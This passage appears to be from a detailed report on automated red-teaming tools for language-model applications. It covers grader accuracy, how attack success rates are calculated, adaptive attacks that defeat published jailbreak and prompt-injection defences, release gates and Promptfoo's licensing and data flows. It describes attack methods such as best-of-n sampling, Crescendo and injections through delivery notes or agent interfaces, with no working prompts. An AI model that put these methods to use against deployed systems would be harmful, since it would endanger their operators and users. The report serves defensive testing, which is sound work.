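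Brokman and colleagues recommended garak for groups that test many different applications, Giskard for teams that want tests tailored from a short description, PyRIT for those who write their own test suites, and CyberSecEval for testing models that write code. This advice applies to the 2024 versions. They proposed that regulators set a minimum grader accuracy for each kind of vulnerability. A tool whose grader missed that minimum would not count as testing for the vulnerability, even if it included the relevant attacks. They also wanted a shared platform where developers could compare their scanners.

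### Grader reliability since 2024

A follow-up from the same laboratory, *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026), supports judging accuracy separately for each kind of attack. The researchers ran 25 of garak's attack categories on three models and collected about 23,000 answers. More than four-fifths of garak's built-in graders were still fixed rules. The researchers graded every answer twice, once with garak's default graders and once with a language model, Grok-4.1. The two verdicts differed on more than 5% of answers in 22 categories, and on more than half in six of those.

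The researchers used a third model, GPT-5.2, as the reference for deciding which grader was right. In the 22 disputed categories, garak's defaults agreed with it 72% of the time and Grok-4.1 89%. These rates measure agreement with another model, which may share some of Grok's mistakes. One of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93%.

The fixed rules did better in four categories. In one of these, which tests whether a model repeats text from its training data, the rules scored 88% and Grok-4.1 scored 79%. String matching suits a test that looks for known text, so the shop has a good reason to keep its street-name rule. Erez and colleagues also found that replacing only the worst few graders raised overall accuracy from 72% to about 82% and added 15 cents to a scan that cost roughly $15. Replacing all of them added $5.25.

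However, a weak judge can be worse than a fixed rule. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four graders with human labels on 596 answers. *Precision* is the share of flagged answers that were harmful, and *recall* is the share of harmful answers that the grader flagged.

| Grader | Type | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | Trained classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 |
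| Phi-3.5-mini | Language-model judge | 0.810 | 0.648 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Language-model judge | 0.940 | 0.174 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Language-model judge | 0.889 | 0.059 |

The classifier missed very little but raised false alarms. The smallest judge caught about one in seventeen harmful answers, so it would have given almost any target an excellent score. All three judges were small models that Gao ran on a single graphics card with an untuned rubric, and the results don't carry over to large commercial models.

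Bin Safi offers an explanation for why small judges miss so much. The study's rubric had separate labels for refusing, evading and complying, and it described evasion as drifting into fiction, general education or disclaimers. Many jailbreaks ask for harmful content inside a story, and the small judges apparently labelled the harmful answers as evasive because of the story. On a second set of 900 answers, Llama 3.1 8B labelled 180 as evasive and none as compliant, yet it agreed with the reference judge 78% of the time because most of the answers were obvious refusals. A grader can therefore have high overall agreement without ever detecting a failure. A simple count of how often it used each label would have revealed the problem.

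In *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, Promptfoo's developers recommend detailed rubrics, writing that different judge models will converge on the same scores once the rubric spells out what passes and what fails. Bin Safi's results suggest that this is optimistic. All eight judges had the same written definitions, but even without the three weakest, the compliance rates from the other five ranged from 12.2% to 24.8% on the first set.

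Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, report much worse results for automated graders. They collected 6,642 human labels on answers that attacks had drawn from four models, then tested four safety judges from the research literature. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless answers, the judges did little better than chance. One of them was the HarmBench classifier, which was 90% accurate in Gao's test. The gap is probably due to how the answers were selected. Gao used answers that the makers of HarmBench had assembled to validate the classifier, while Schwinn and colleagues labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged, which removed the easy refusals. Their result is a reason not to rely on one automated grader to confirm what another has flagged, but it is not a general accuracy rate.

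Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem. Erez and colleagues found that a majority vote of three judges was slightly less accurate than the best judge alone. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

Teams now have better judges than in 2024 and know more about where each kind fails. But a judge's published accuracy may not hold for a team's own application, so someone still has to label a sample of the application's answers by hand to check it.

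### What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate is unambiguous only when the tester sends each request once. Most tests try each request several times, and then there are two common ways to calculate it. With *K* attempts at each of *n* requests:

- average rate = successful attempts ÷ (*n* × *K*)
- best-of-*K* rate = requests with at least one success ÷ *n*

Suppose the shop's tester tries ten requests 20 times each, and five of the requests succeed once each while the other five never do. The average rate is 5/200, or 2.5%, and the best-of-20 rate is 5/10, or 50%. The first estimates how often a single attempt works, and the second estimates how often an attacker who tries 20 times gets through. Both are legitimate, but if a report gives only "the attack success rate", readers can't tell which one it is.

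#### The number of attempts

If one request has the same chance *p* of succeeding each time, the chance of at least one success in *K* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

With *p* at 1%, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% in ten attempts, 39.5% in 50 and 98.0% in 392. The figure of 392 attempts comes from a published comparison that *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticizes. The earlier researchers had reported 89% success for their own attack and 31% for a rival, but they had given their own attack 392 answers per request and the rival only one.

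Chouldechova and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B Chat a set of harmful questions 50 times each, at a high temperature and with no jailbreak. For 83% of the questions, at least one answer counted as a success. In another study, which used a different judge, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on the same model. Much of the apparent success of jailbreaks may therefore come from repeated attempts.

The formula applies to a single request and can be badly wrong when a tester uses it on an average across requests. If one request in a hundred always works and the rest never do, the average success rate stays at 1% however many attempts the attacker makes. Real targets fall between this extreme and one where every request is equally likely to work. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, in which a prompt injection against an agent operating a graphical interface,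 with no added safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. The formula would have predicted 86% after just ten attempts if every case had been equally vulnerable, so some cases must have been much harder than others.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes this variation with a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for probabilities, which has two parameters, α and β. For a large number of attempts *N*, the best-of-*N* rate is approximately

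1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × *N*^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. A small α means that many requests have almost no chance of succeeding. If α is 0.5, four times as many attempts will halve the share of requests that have not yet worked. If α is 0.1, halving it takes about a thousand times as many. A team can fit the curve to a modest number of attempts and estimate what a more patient attacker would achieve, provided that the attacker keeps using the same method.

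The number of attempts can change which attack looks stronger. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared several attacks using the same number of calls to Llama 3.1 8B. After five calls, Tree of Attacks with Pruning led best-of-n by 60.5% to 43.5%. After 100 calls, best-of-n led by 96.0% to 91.5%.

Some of that late gain may come from errors by the grader, a version of Llama Guard in this experiment. Each extra attempt is another chance for a grader to flag a harmless answer. If it wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of 100 harmless answers is more than 99%. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, best-of-n had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after they corrected for false positives.

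#### The attack set and the definition of success

A test can also start from requests that nobody should refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some of the 160 supposedly forbidden questions in one set asked for tips on using adult dating apps or how adult websites' subscription model works. Of ten questions about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were fine to answer. The original study had reported success rates above 80% in that category. Promptfoo suggests running the requests first with no attack strategy. If many already succeed, the problem is probably the questions or the rubric.

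Two sound sets of requests can give different results for the same target. In Bin Safi's data, one target failed to refuse 58.1% of attacks built on one published collection and 42.8% of those built on another.

The definition of success matters at least as much. Bin Safi's reference judge classified the target as complying with 16.9% of the attacks and clearly refusing 48.0%. A tool that counts every answer except a clear refusal as a success would report a 52.0% success rate for the same conversations.

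#### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing rates fairly. The rates must estimate comparable quantities, which rules out comparing a rate for one attempt with a rate for 392 attempts. Each rate must also be a valid measure of its quantity, which depends on the requests and the grader.

Using the same grader for both targets doesn't guarantee the second condition. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail on half of the attacks, and the grader is 80% accurate on both. The grader catches 76% of real failures and wrongly flags 16% of acceptable answers on system A, compared with 90% and 30% on system B. The reported failure rates are therefore 46% for A and 60% for B, although the systems are equally vulnerable. A grader's error rates can differ between systems because of a model's style of refusing, or because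 the grader favors answers from its own maker's models.

Most comparisons between published scores from different tools don't meet these conditions. A team can meet them far more easily when it compares two versions of its own application, because it can keep the requests, the number of attempts and the rubric fixed.

### Correcting a rate for grader errors

A team that knows how often its grader errs can correct the reported rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the method. *Sensitivity* is the share of real failures that the grader catches, which is the same as recall. *Specificity* is the share of acceptable answers that it passes. The reported rate combines the failures it catches with its false alarms:

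reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a scan reports 12%, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07/0.75, or about 9.3%.

In a scan of 1,000 answers, the grader would flag 120 as failures. Of these, about 75 would be real failures and 45 would be false alarms. The grader would also miss about 19 real failures, so the true total would be about 93 (the figures are rounded). Correcting for these errors changes the total only modestly, from 120 to about 93, but more than a third of the flagged answers an engineer opens would not be failures.

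The accuracy of the corrected rate depends on the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. If the team measured specificity on 100 acceptable answers and the grader passed 95, the true specificity could plausibly be between 0.89 and 0.98. With a sensitivity of 0.80, the corrected rate would then range from about 1% to 13%. A hundred labelled answers can show that a grader is very inaccurate, but they are too few to measure a low failure rate.

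The estimates also apply to only one target. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against applying the same correction to several models without evidence that the grader treats them alike. If the shop switches to another model, someone should label a new sample of answers.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Even a perfect grader would judge only the attacks in the scan, and the results can depend heavily on which attacks those are. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among others, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence's design, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most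 of them.

Researchers tested the defences with automated attacks and a competition in which more than 500 people attacked them by hand. Two of the defences try to keep an agent focused on its user's task, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the user's request after any outside text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so grader errors don't explain the difference.

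Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, tested each defence on its own, and picked the method they thought most likely to beat it. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that such attacks work with little computing power. A company that combines several defences and blocks suspicious accounts would be harder to attack.

The adaptive strategies in a standard red-teaming tool may not be enough to test a defence. Nasr and colleagues criticise evaluations that run a generic method, such as Tree of Attacks, on a small budget without adjusting it to the defence. A default scan with garak, PyRIT or Promptfoo fits that description, if it includes an adaptive strategy at all.

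### What a passed scan establishes

Suppose the shop's tester makes 300 independent attempts to get B's order from A's account, and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each attempt had a chance *p* of working, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)^300. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

If every attempt fails, dividing three by the number of attempts gives an approximate upper limit on the true success rate. After 300 failed attempts, for example, the tester can say with 95% confidence that attempts of this kind succeed no more than about 1% of the time. At a rate of 1%, an attacker who tries 300 times still has a 95% chance of getting through at least once.

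The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which may not be true if the tool wrote five requests and sent each in 60 slightly different versions. In the extreme case, where all versions of a request succeed or fail together, the tester has effectively made only five attempts, and the upper bound rises to 45%.

The 1% bound also assumes that the grader catches every success. If the grader's sensitivity is 0.80, the bound rises only to about 1.2%, but with the smallest judge in Gao's comparison it rises to about 17%.

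The bound covers only the kind of attack that the tester tried. Three hundred requests typed from a customer's account provide no evidence about how the assistant would handle an instruction hidden in a delivery note or a request from an employee. The Claude Opus 4.6 figures show how large such differences can be. In a restricted coding environment, the injection failed in all 200 attempts, which gives an upper bound of about 1.5%. In the graphical interface, the first attempt against the same model succeeded 17.8% of the time.

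More attempts of the same kind don't remove this limit. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, acknowledges that the way developers train their models has made such attacks much harder. He still advises against deploying a system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage, because even after 6,000 failed attempts, someone with a more sophisticated approach might succeed.

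A pass is most informative after a repair. If a scan has repeatedly obtained B's address and the same attacks fail after the engineers change the code, the shop has good evidence that it has closed that route. The result applies to the version and settings scanned, and a new model or a rewritten system prompt can undo it. For this fault, a permission check in the lookup function gives stronger assurance than any scan, because it works however the request is worded.

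## How teams use the tools

Teams use red-teaming tools in three main ways. Developers run them automatically as an application changes, auditors run larger scans from time to time, and professional red teamers use them to speed up attacks they plan themselves. One tool can serve all three purposes, but a developer checking whether yesterday's change broke something needs different settings from an auditor looking for faults nobody has thought of.

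### Checking each release

Most software teams automatically test each proposed code change, a practice called continuous integration (CI). Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security* gives sample settings for adding its scans to GitHub, GitLab and Jenkins, three systems that run such tests.

Teams first configure the tool. Promptfoo's *Getting started* takes the user through describing the application, connecting to it, and choosing plugins and strategies. The choices go into a file that the team can keep with its code. The scan then writes several hundred adversarial inputs, saves them in a second file and sends them to the application.

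In the samples, ordinary quality tests run on every proposed change to a prompt, but red-team scans run once a day. Promptfoo doesn't explain the difference, but the reason is probably time and cost. A daily scan can also catch changes the shop didn't make, such as an update to the rented model. But a faulty change could be live for most of a day before the scan finds it. The shop could run a dozen fixed requests for B's order on every change and run the full scan at night.

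Someone then triages the results by reading the flagged answers and discarding the false alarms. The reviewer has to find out what the application did, which may differ from what its answer says. In NVISO's demonstration, the grader failed one answer because it claimed to have retrieved a confidential file of airline contract rates, but the answer went on to give general instructions for booking travel. That mismatch meant little because NVISO's tools returned made-up data, but a language model can also invent a document that it never opened. A log of function calls would show whether the application had opened the file, and the invented street name serves the same purpose in the shop example.

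Graders sometimes miss failures, so the person doing triage should also read some of the passed answers. Successful attacks copy private data into the scan's results. Promptfoo has settings that remove answers and test inputs from saved results, but then nobody can check the verdicts. Using test accounts with invented customers keeps real customers' data out of the results.

After an engineer fixes the lookup function, the team can replay the saved attacks to see whether they still work. It should then generate new ones, in case the fix blocked only the old wording. The attack that exposed the fault becomes a *regression test*, which runs on every later change to check whether the fault has come back.

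Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) announced RAMPART, a framework for writing such tests. Microsoft built it on PyRIT, which is mainly for security researchers who attack a finished system, but intends RAMPART for the engineers who develop an agent. A RAMPART test connects to the agent, runs a scenario and checks what happened, including which tools the agent called and any side effects. RAMPART's most mature tests cover indirect prompt injection. If the shop's engineers let the assistant read delivery notes, they could add a test with a hostile note in the same code change. Hatem Ayad, a former Microsoft employee and now chief technology officer of Clarvos, told IT Brew that teams have to be close to Microsoft's ecosystem to use RAMPART.

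### When a score should block a release

A *release gate* is a rule that stops a release when tests fail. Promptfoo's examples include one gate that stops the release after any failure and another that stops it if fewer than 95% of tests pass. Either gate can produce badly wrong results if a language model grades the tests.

Suppose the shop runs 60 tests, its assistant answers all of them acceptably, and the grader wrongly flags 5% of acceptable answers. If the grader's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. The strict gate would stop nearly every good release, and the engineers would soon start overriding it.

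The 95% gate avoids this by letting three of the 60 tests fail. But all three failures could be answers containing B's address, and the gate would count them the same as slightly off-topic replies. Promptfoo's sample formula also leaves out tests that ended in an error, because it divides the passes by the passes plus the failures. If the shop's service crashed during the scan, the pass rate could still be high even though most tests never finished.

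RAMPART can repeat a test and require the agent to behave safely in a set share of the runs, such as 80% in Microsoft's example. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who leads the team responsible for RAMPART, told IT Brew that an agent may refuse an attack twice and allow it the third time, and that attackers will keep trying. This is a good reason to repeat tests and to avoid a lenient threshold for serious failures. An assistant that gave away another person's address in an average of one run in ten would pass a ten-run test with an 80% threshold about 93% of the time.

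A gate should therefore be strict where a fixed rule can decide the result. The shop can safely block a release if B's street name appears in a reply to A, if the lookup function returns another customer's record, or if a repaired fault comes back. A model-graded score is more useful as an alarm. If the failure rate on the same saved tests rises from 2% to 10% after a change, someone should read the answers before the release goes ahead. A gate shouldn't depend on the overall score from newly generated attacks, because that score can change even if the application stays the same.

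### Periodic audits and the OWASP lists

Release checks need to repeat the same tests so that teams can compare the results. An audit can take more time, and should use new attacks, longer conversations and accounts with different permissions. A company can run the audit itself or hire a consultancy. Some products reduce the work of setting up a scan. For example, Microsoft (2025) built PyRIT into the AI Red Teaming Agent in Foundry, its platform for developing AI applications, to run automated tests of models and agents.

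Many readers of an audit report, such as managers and customers, never read the logs. To give them a familiar summary, several tools match their findings to published lists of risks. The best known lists come from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. Its Top 10 for language model applications includes prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and *excessive agency*, which means giving a model more power to act than it needs. OWASP has a separate list of ten risks for agents.

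Matching attacks to risk labels can be quite mechanical. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, a May 2026 paper from the security company Dreadnode, describes a system that assigns labels according to the attack's goal and method. The paper lists labels for six of the ten risks on OWASP's list for language model applications. In its case study, the goals ranged from writing ransomware to writing a job advertisement with gendered language, but the summary of labels includes only one OWASP risk, prompt injection. A manager who read only that label would learn very little about what the model had done.

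Covering a category is also much easier than testing it well. Disclosure of sensitive information includes leaks of both B's address and the shop's passwords. A tool could run five tests that all ask for passwords, pass the assistant on each and mark the category as covered, without asking for another customer's order. Even for passwords, five passes are compatible with a true attack success rate as high as 45%, by the calculation in the previous section.

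The lists are still useful for finding gaps, since an empty category shows that nobody tested for that risk. To judge a category with results, a reader needs to know how many attempts the tool made, which methods it used, whether the tests involved the application's own data and rules, and how often the grader is wrong on that kind of answer.

### Microsoft's experience with PyRIT

Microsoft's AI Red Team has published several accounts of its work. In one, Kumar, Zunger and colleagues (2025) drew eight lessons from testing more than 100 generative AI products, including that automation can help cover more of the risks and that the human element is crucial. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* reported that the team had tested these products in 80 operations since 2021. Apps and features made up 45% of the products, models 24%, plugins 16% and copilots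 15%, so about three-quarters of the work went beyond testing a model on its own.

Microsoft's 2024 paper on PyRIT reports that the team had used the tool in more than 100 operations. That can't be right if the team had carried out only 80 by the time of the later paper. The figure may be a count of products instead of operations. The pace has since increased, from 67 operations in 2024, according to DIGIT, to more than 100 in 2025, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026).

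The most detailed example in the PyRIT paper is the testing of Phi-3, a family of small models that Microsoft released in 2024. The red team spent six weeks preparing hundreds of prompts and prompt-image pairs and testing successive versions of the models for 15 kinds of harm. When it found problems, the developers trained the model further and sent it back for another round. Microsoft reported that harmful answers fell significantly in every category.

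For the text models, the team simulated a low-skilled and an intermediate attacker, testing each in single messages and in conversations of five or eight turns. PyRIT produced variants of the prompts, sent them in bulk, collected the answers and used a language model to score them. It also automated the low-skilled attacker's conversations. People conducted the intermediate attacker's conversations by hand, using methods similar to Crescendo.

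Microsoft gives no percentage for how much of its work stayed manual. In the Phi-3 tests, people ran one of the four combinations of attacker and conversation length by hand. That count doesn't show how much of the work they did, because they also wrote the original prompts and the scoring instructions, and a hand-run conversation takes far longer than an automated one. The division of labour has probably changed since then, because PyRIT can now run Crescendo automatically.

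Some of the remaining human work requires knowledge that the team may lack. In July 2026, Microsoft said that misuse and harm can vary greatly between regions and languages, and announced a network of outside testers. The network includes 18 universities on six continents, according to Microsoft's transparency report. During the year the report covers, the company also worked with ten firms with general experience in AI risk and red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks such as biological and chemical weapons.

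PyRIT also leaves some technical checks to its users. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, it doesn't run agents or call their tools itself, and it doesn't test whether the surrounding system enforces its limits. If the shop's assistant replied that it had emailed B's address to a stranger, an operator using PyRIT would have to check the outbox to find out whether the email was sent.

### Agents that run the tests

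Dreadnode's paper describes an agent that takes over much of the operator's work with tools like PyRIT. The operator describes a goal in plain language, such as testing whether a model will write malware. The agent chooses from more than 45 attacks, 450 ways of transforming a prompt and 130 scorers, then writes a Python script, runs it and summarises the results. The operator can then ask the agent to try another attack or translate the prompts, without having to describe the target again. People can inspect and rerun the scripts.

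Dreadnode sells access to the platform the agent needs, so it has a commercial interest in the results. But its researchers know the older tools well. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, the paper's first author, also co-wrote Microsoft's PyRIT paper.

The researchers tested the agent on Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta. They gave the agent 68 goals involving harmful content or bias. It used three multi-step attacks, including Crescendo and Tree of Attacks, and sent the prompts either unchanged or with one of four transformations. It ran 674 attacks in about three hours, averaging 11 attempts per attack, and the operator wrote no code.

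*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* reports an attack success rate of 85%, but its own breakdown supports a lower figure:

| Outcome | Attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full jailbreak | 401 | 59.5% |
| Partial compliance | 20 | 3.0% |
| Refusal | 253 | 37.5% |

The 85% matches the paper's count of 573 "findings" from 674 attacks. Only 421 attacks ended in full or partial compliance, so the other 152 findings must have come from attacks that the paper classifies as refusals. The paper also lists 152 low-severity findings, which are probably the same ones. Without those 152, the success rate is 62.5%, or 59.5% for full jailbreaks alone.

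Those rates also depend on Kimi K2, the model that both wrote the attacks and judged the answers. Users can correct its verdicts on the platform, but the paper doesn't report how often those verdicts were wrong in this test. It does warn that automated judges can exaggerate severity or mistake partial compliance for a full jailbreak.

The claim that the agent cuts the work "from weeks to hours" has even less support. The researchers measured the three hours, but nobody ran the same test with PyRIT or another tool to see whether it would take weeks. The researchers acknowledge that the test was limited and say that a full assessment takes days in their commercial work. They also didn't compare the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's.

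The six weeks that Microsoft spent on Phi-3 are not a fair comparison for Dreadnode's test, because they included writing the prompts, testing images as well as text, and several rounds of retraining. Dreadnode started with a ready-made set of goals and tested one model.

The paper cites better evidence for automation in general, from an earlier study with two of the same authors. Across 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 hacking challenges for language models, automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Skill may explain some of the difference, since people who can automate an attack may also be better attackers.

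An agent like Dreadnode's could plausibly save a skilled operator a lot of programming. The case study gives less evidence on whether it would help someone without that skill, who would find it harder to notice a poor choice of attack or a wrong verdict. The study also tested a model without an application around it. To look for the shop's fault, someone would still have to tell the agent that customers A and B exist and that A mustn't see B's order.

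### How many people use the tools

The published figures for Promptfoo's users differ because they measure different things at different times. The founders, Webster and D'Angelo, gave the highest figures in March 2026, when they agreed to sell the company. They wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool and 130,000 were active each month. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reported the sale with a figure of more than 125,000 developers, which Promptfoo had given when it raised money in July 2025.

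| Figure | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 350,000+ | Developers who have ever used Promptfoo | March 2026 |
| 130,000 | Developers active each month | March 2026 |
| 125,000+ | Developers using the open-source version | July 2025 |

The last two numbers are close, but growth may not have stalled. The Next Web's wording doesn't make clear whether the 2025 figure was a running total or a count of current users. If it was a running total, the number of people who had tried Promptfoo nearly tripled in eight months. If it counted current users, the increase was small.

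The available figures for Promptfoo's use at large companies may not measure the same thing. In 2025, Promptfoo counted more than 30 companies in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies by revenue, running its paid enterprise platform in production. In 2026, Webster and D'Angelo wrote that teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500, or over 125 companies, relied on Promptfoo. They didn't specify the paid platform, so their figure may include companies where a few engineers use the free version.

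Promptfoo reported all these numbers itself and didn't explain in the announcement how it identified developers or what it counted as activity. Like the project's GitHub stars, the numbers also include people who only compare prompts, so far fewer people could be using the tool for red teaming.

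## What "open source" covers in these tools

Promptfoo's MIT licence lets anyone use, change or sell its code. However, most of its attack generators rely on servers that its owner runs, and the licence gives nobody a right to use those servers. People who call a tool open source may have any of five things in mind:

- the right to use, copy and change the code
- open development, in which outsiders can follow the work and contribute to it
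- free *hosted inference*, meaning model calls that the tool makes on its owner's servers at the owner's expense
- access to the attack data, such as the prompts, templates and trained models behind the attack generators
- rights in the name

An open-source licence gives users rights to the code, and usually to any attack data in the same repository, but everything else on the list depends on the owner.

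### What the licences grant

Promptfoo and PyRIT use the MIT licence, garak uses Apache 2.0, and promptmap uses version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPL). All three licences let anyone run, study, change and share the software free of charge for any purpose, including business. Their conditions apply mainly to people who pass the software on.

| | MIT | Apache 2.0 | GPL 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
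| Main condition for passing on copies | Keep the copyright notice and licence text | Keep the notices and mark changed files | Provide the source code under the GPL |
| Selling a modified version with secret source code | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Patents | No express permission | Permission from contributors, which ends for anyone who sues over patents in the software | Permission from contributors |
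| The project's name | Not mentioned | Excluded, except to say where the code came from | Authors may withhold it |
| Withdrawal by the owner | Not mentioned | Irrevocable | Irrevocable while the user keeps to the terms |

A security company could build garak into a closed product and sell it. If it sold a product built on promptmap, the GPL's rule about source code, called *copyleft*, would require it to give its customers the source code. The rule applies only when the company hands over copies, so it could still keep its changes to promptmap secret by running the program on its own servers and selling access.

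OpenHunterAI is a boundary case because its licence allows only noncommercial use. Such a licence can let people read and change the code, but the Open Source Definition, a standard maintained by the non-profit Open Source Initiative, rules out limits on business use. Software with these limits is usually called *source-available*. The shop would probably need separate permission to test its assistant with a noncommercial tool, since the assistant is part of its business.

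### What a buyer can change

A company that buys a project licensed under MIT or Apache 2.0 can release the next version under any terms, as long as it keeps the required notices on other people's code. It can also move features into a paid edition, stop accepting contributions or close the public repository.

OpenAI can't take back the versions of Promptfoo already released. Promptfoo 0.125.1 came out under the MIT licence in October 2026, so anyone with a copy can keep using, changing and publishing it. The licence doesn't contain the word "irrevocable", but the usual view is that an owner can't withdraw the permission from people who have complied with the terms.

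An old copy does become less useful, though. According to Promptfoo's *Security Policy*, the project doesn't add security fixes to earlier releases, so anyone still using one would have to patch it themselves.

Outside contributors' rights in their code can limit what a buyer does with a project, depending on the licence. Contributors normally keep the copyright in what they write and license it to everyone on the project's terms. Some projects also ask them to sign a *contributor licence agreement*, which gives the owner wider rights, often including the right to release the contribution under other licences.

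Such an agreement makes little difference to a buyer under MIT or Apache 2.0, because these licences already allow contributions to be used in a closed product. It can matter a great deal under the GPL. Someone who bought promptmap and wanted to sell a closed version would need one from every outside contributor, or would have to ask each of them for permission or replace their code. Garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo have permissive licences, which make it easy for companies to adopt the tools and for a new owner to close them.

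None of the three licences requires an owner to develop in public. Promptfoo still invites contributions on its project page, but its maintainers decide which ones to accept. When OpenAI (2026) announced the purchase, it said it would continue building the open-source project, and Webster and D'Angelo wrote that Promptfoo would remain open source. These public commitments aren't licence terms, and neither announcement mentions free hosted inference.

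### The parts of Promptfoo that run on its owner's servers

Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* lists 157 attack generators and marks 115 of them (73%) as using remote inference in the free edition. The share varies a lot by category.

| Category | Generators | Marked as remote |
|---|---|---|
| Security and access control | 58 | 43 |
| Compliance and legal | 42 | 38 |
| Trust and safety | 30 | 26 |
| Brand | 14 | 8 |
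| Published research datasets | 11 | 0 |
| Custom | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 157 | 115 |

The true number may be slightly higher. Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy* says that the e-commerce generators and everything in the "harmful" group are remote-only, but the list doesn't mark four e-commerce generators and one for malicious code as remote-only. Counting those five would bring the total to 120.

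`bola`, the most obvious generator for the shop's missing check, works only through the hosted service. So does the generator for indirect prompt injection, which the shop would want for its delivery notes. But `policy` can run on a model that the shop chooses, and given the shop's rule about other customers' orders, it can produce many of the same requests for B's address as `bola`. The generator for personal data exposed through a database also works without the hosted service.

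The strategies depend less on the owner's servers. Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies* marks 11 of 33 as remote, but these include the ones most people will use. The remote strategies include Meta and Composite, the two jailbreak strategies in a default scan, and Hydra, which Promptfoo recommends for multi-turn conversations.

The strategies that don't need the hosted service include Crescendo, Tree of Attacks and a simpler jailbreak that refines a prompt over several attempts. Promptfoo estimates that Crescendo raises the attack success rate by 70–90%, the same range it gives for Meta and Hydra. It doesn't explain how it measured these ranges, so they are weak evidence that the strategies are equally effective.

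Promptfoo probably hosts the generators partly for technical reasons. Its documentation calls one group of remote generators "unaligned", which suggests that they use a model without the usual safety training so that it won't refuse to write the attacks. This reason applies less to `bola`, since most models will write a polite request for somebody else's order.

The hosting is also part of a business model called *open core*, in which a company gives away a basic version and sells further features. Promptfoo's *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes* lists paid plans with team accounts, continuous monitoring and higher red-teaming limits. The most extensive plan runs on the customer's own infrastructure and includes self-hosted inference for every generator. Customers must therefore pay to run the remote generators outside Promptfoo's servers.

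### What leaves the user's machine

Promptfoo always tests the target from the user's machine, but it may write attacks and grade answers elsewhere. If the user has neither an OpenAI key nor a login for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Promptfoo's servers do both by default. To write the attacks, the servers receive the description of the application, the settings of the chosen generators and the user's email address. To grade an answer, they receive the prompt, the target's reply and the grading criteria.

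At the shop, that would include the description of what customer A may see, each request for customer B's order and each reply. If the assistant revealed a real customer's address, the address would also be sent to an outside company's server, which is another reason to test with invented customers.

Promptfoo doesn't send files that the user hasn't included in the test, or keys stored in environment variables. But it can send anything typed into its setup forms for connecting to a target, including login tokens, and it advises against entering real secrets there. Its command for creating poisoned test documents always sends the whole document to the hosted service, even when the user has a key.

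With an OpenAI key, the user's own OpenAI account handles the generation and grading that don't require Promptfoo's servers. *Data Handling and Privacy* says that Promptfoo's servers then usually receive only telemetry, but a default scan sends more because it includes the hosted strategies Meta and Composite. Some hosted strategies also need the conversation so far, so the target's replies can reach Promptfoo's servers even if the team grades them with its own model. A team that doesn't want OpenAI to receive the material, either through the team's own account or through Promptfoo, has to choose another provider and avoid the features that use Promptfoo's servers.

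Promptfoo's ordinary quality tests keep prompts on the user's machine only if the model under test also runs there. Otherwise, the prompts go to the model's provider, although the project page says of these tests that "your prompts never leave your machine". That statement doesn't describe red-team scans that use hosted inference.

#### Telemetry

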